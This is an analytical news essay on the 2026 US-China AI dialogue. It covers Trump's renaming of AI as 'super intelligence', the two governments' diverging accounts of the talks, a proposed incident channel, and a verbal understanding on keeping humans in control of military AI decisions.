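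On 22 September 2026 President Trump used the name "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. Three days later, after his summit with Xi in Washington, the White House claimed in a fact sheet that the US and China had agreed to use this term, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the fact sheet, they would also hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next meeting by November, and open a channel to warn each other about "SI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also attributes the agreement on the term to the White House.

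The Chinese account, published on 26 September, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". When reporters asked the foreign ministry about the difference, a spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that AI was still advancing and that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus in light of how the process may evolve".

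The spokesperson politely expressed respect for the choice of word but did not adopt it, and spoke of seeking a consensus, which implied that the governments had not yet reached one. This in effect denied the White House's claim without calling it false. Xinhua's Japanese service reported that two days later Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to Washington through the "intergovernmental dialogue on AI", and repeated that the UN should have the central role in governing the technology.

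#### What the dialogue produced

The talks were planned before the new name appeared. In May 2026, around the time of Trump's state visit to China, Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on "AI governance". South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs as a concern shared by both governments.

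China and the United States did not even clearly agree on whether the dialogue had begun. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that on 24 September China's commerce ministry said the two sides had just held their first dialogue on AI, as part of the eighth round of their trade talks. The White House's phrase "next meeting" fits that account. But on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department responsible, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

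Trade officials seem to be responsible. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who run the tariff negotiations, chaired the September session, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Officials who negotiate over tariffs and chips may be tempted to trade concessions on one subject for gains on another, and they know less about testing models than the staff of a safety institute. But they meet often and their presidents listen to them, which is not true of most safety specialists.

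Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that he wanted a direct channel for either side to warn the other promptly of a serious incident. He also expected the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Exchanging test methods would be a considerable step, because China has had no part in designing the tests used by the network of AI safety institutes.

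Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel's American and Chinese names could lead to different answers. An "SI incident" could be a failure of any AI system in Trump's sense of the term, but in Bostrom's sense it could not happen until a superintelligence existed, when the channel might be of little help. The Chinese phrase, "AI-related incident", is more usable, though it gives no threshold either.

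The clearest result in November came from the presidents themselves. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not act autonomously in major military operations. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip and said competition between the two countries would not affect it, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

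VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Xi's reported words in Shenzhen were about keeping AI under human control in general and did not mention armed forces, so the only evidence of a military understanding is an American official's summary of the conversation. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The Shenzhen understanding is much broader, but there is no text to hold either army to. "Major" is also undefined, so each army could decide that a drone swarm or an automatic air defence system falls outside it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He thought that without clear limits,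 commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendation.

United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the November session for the 27th, and that their teams had been working out the agenda and participants online and in person. The newspaper called the meeting the "AI dialogue". Neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December, so it is unclear whether the session took place, or under what name. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

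#### Chinese readings

Chinese journalists put the new word in quotation marks, treating it as a politician's coinage that they didn't intend to adopt. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report on Bessent's speech in New York, does this with 超级智能 (superintelligence) in both the headline and the text. In English, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) writes of safeguards for "what he called 'super intelligence'".

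The commentators were more interested in chips. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department had issued its new rule on chips rented abroad. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage the risks together while the United States kept its technological advantage. Trump had given Cui good grounds for this view at his press conference on 20 November, when he said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, that America was first and China second, and that "whoever wins SI wins".

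A China Daily editorial had made the point more harshly on 12 November. It accused the United States of saying one thing and doing another by advocating cooperation on AI while limiting high-technology exports to China, and asked Washington not to turn technical questions into politics or a confrontation between camps. The two policies are more compatible than the editorial suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons for decades without selling each other weapons components. Bessent similarly wanted to talk while keeping the lead and the chip restrictions, and called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. But such language gives Beijing reason to doubt that the talks on risk are only about risk.

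The mild reaction to the name may seem odd, since Chinese scholars care so much about definitions. One explanation is that the stakes were low. "SI" has no duties attached to it so far, and agreements between the two countries normally exist in both languages, so each government can go on using its own term at home. A dispute over the name might matter a good deal if the two governments ever negotiated inspections or limits for a defined class of systems. Another explanation is that objecting would have turned a friendly summit into an argument about vocabulary, and Beijing had nothing to gain from that.

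The renaming has had more effect in the United States. VOA, the American government's foreign broadcaster, now writes of "SI (commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI)", which suggests that its readers still need the older term. The same article describes an essay of 22 November by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who uses the word in Bostrom's sense and finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence". Trump, in Shenzhen, called superintelligence "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". He and Ansari could both be right, since they were talking about different things, but a voter who hears both remarks will think they disagree.

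If Trump's usage catches on, people who worry about the hypothetical system will lose their word for it. A ban on "super intelligence" would sound like a ban on ordinary AI, such as translation software. Chinese officials were content to let Washington have the term. They may have noticed that they lost nothing by it, because they have used "loss of control" for the danger and "AI" for the technology all along.

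On 24 November Gilad Abiri, a law professor who writes in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, proposed that, with talks on risk agreed, the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. The vocabulary would matter more if it did, because such a duty has to specify which systems it covers. "SI" in Trump's sense would cover every system, including spam filters, while in Bostrom's sense it might cover none.
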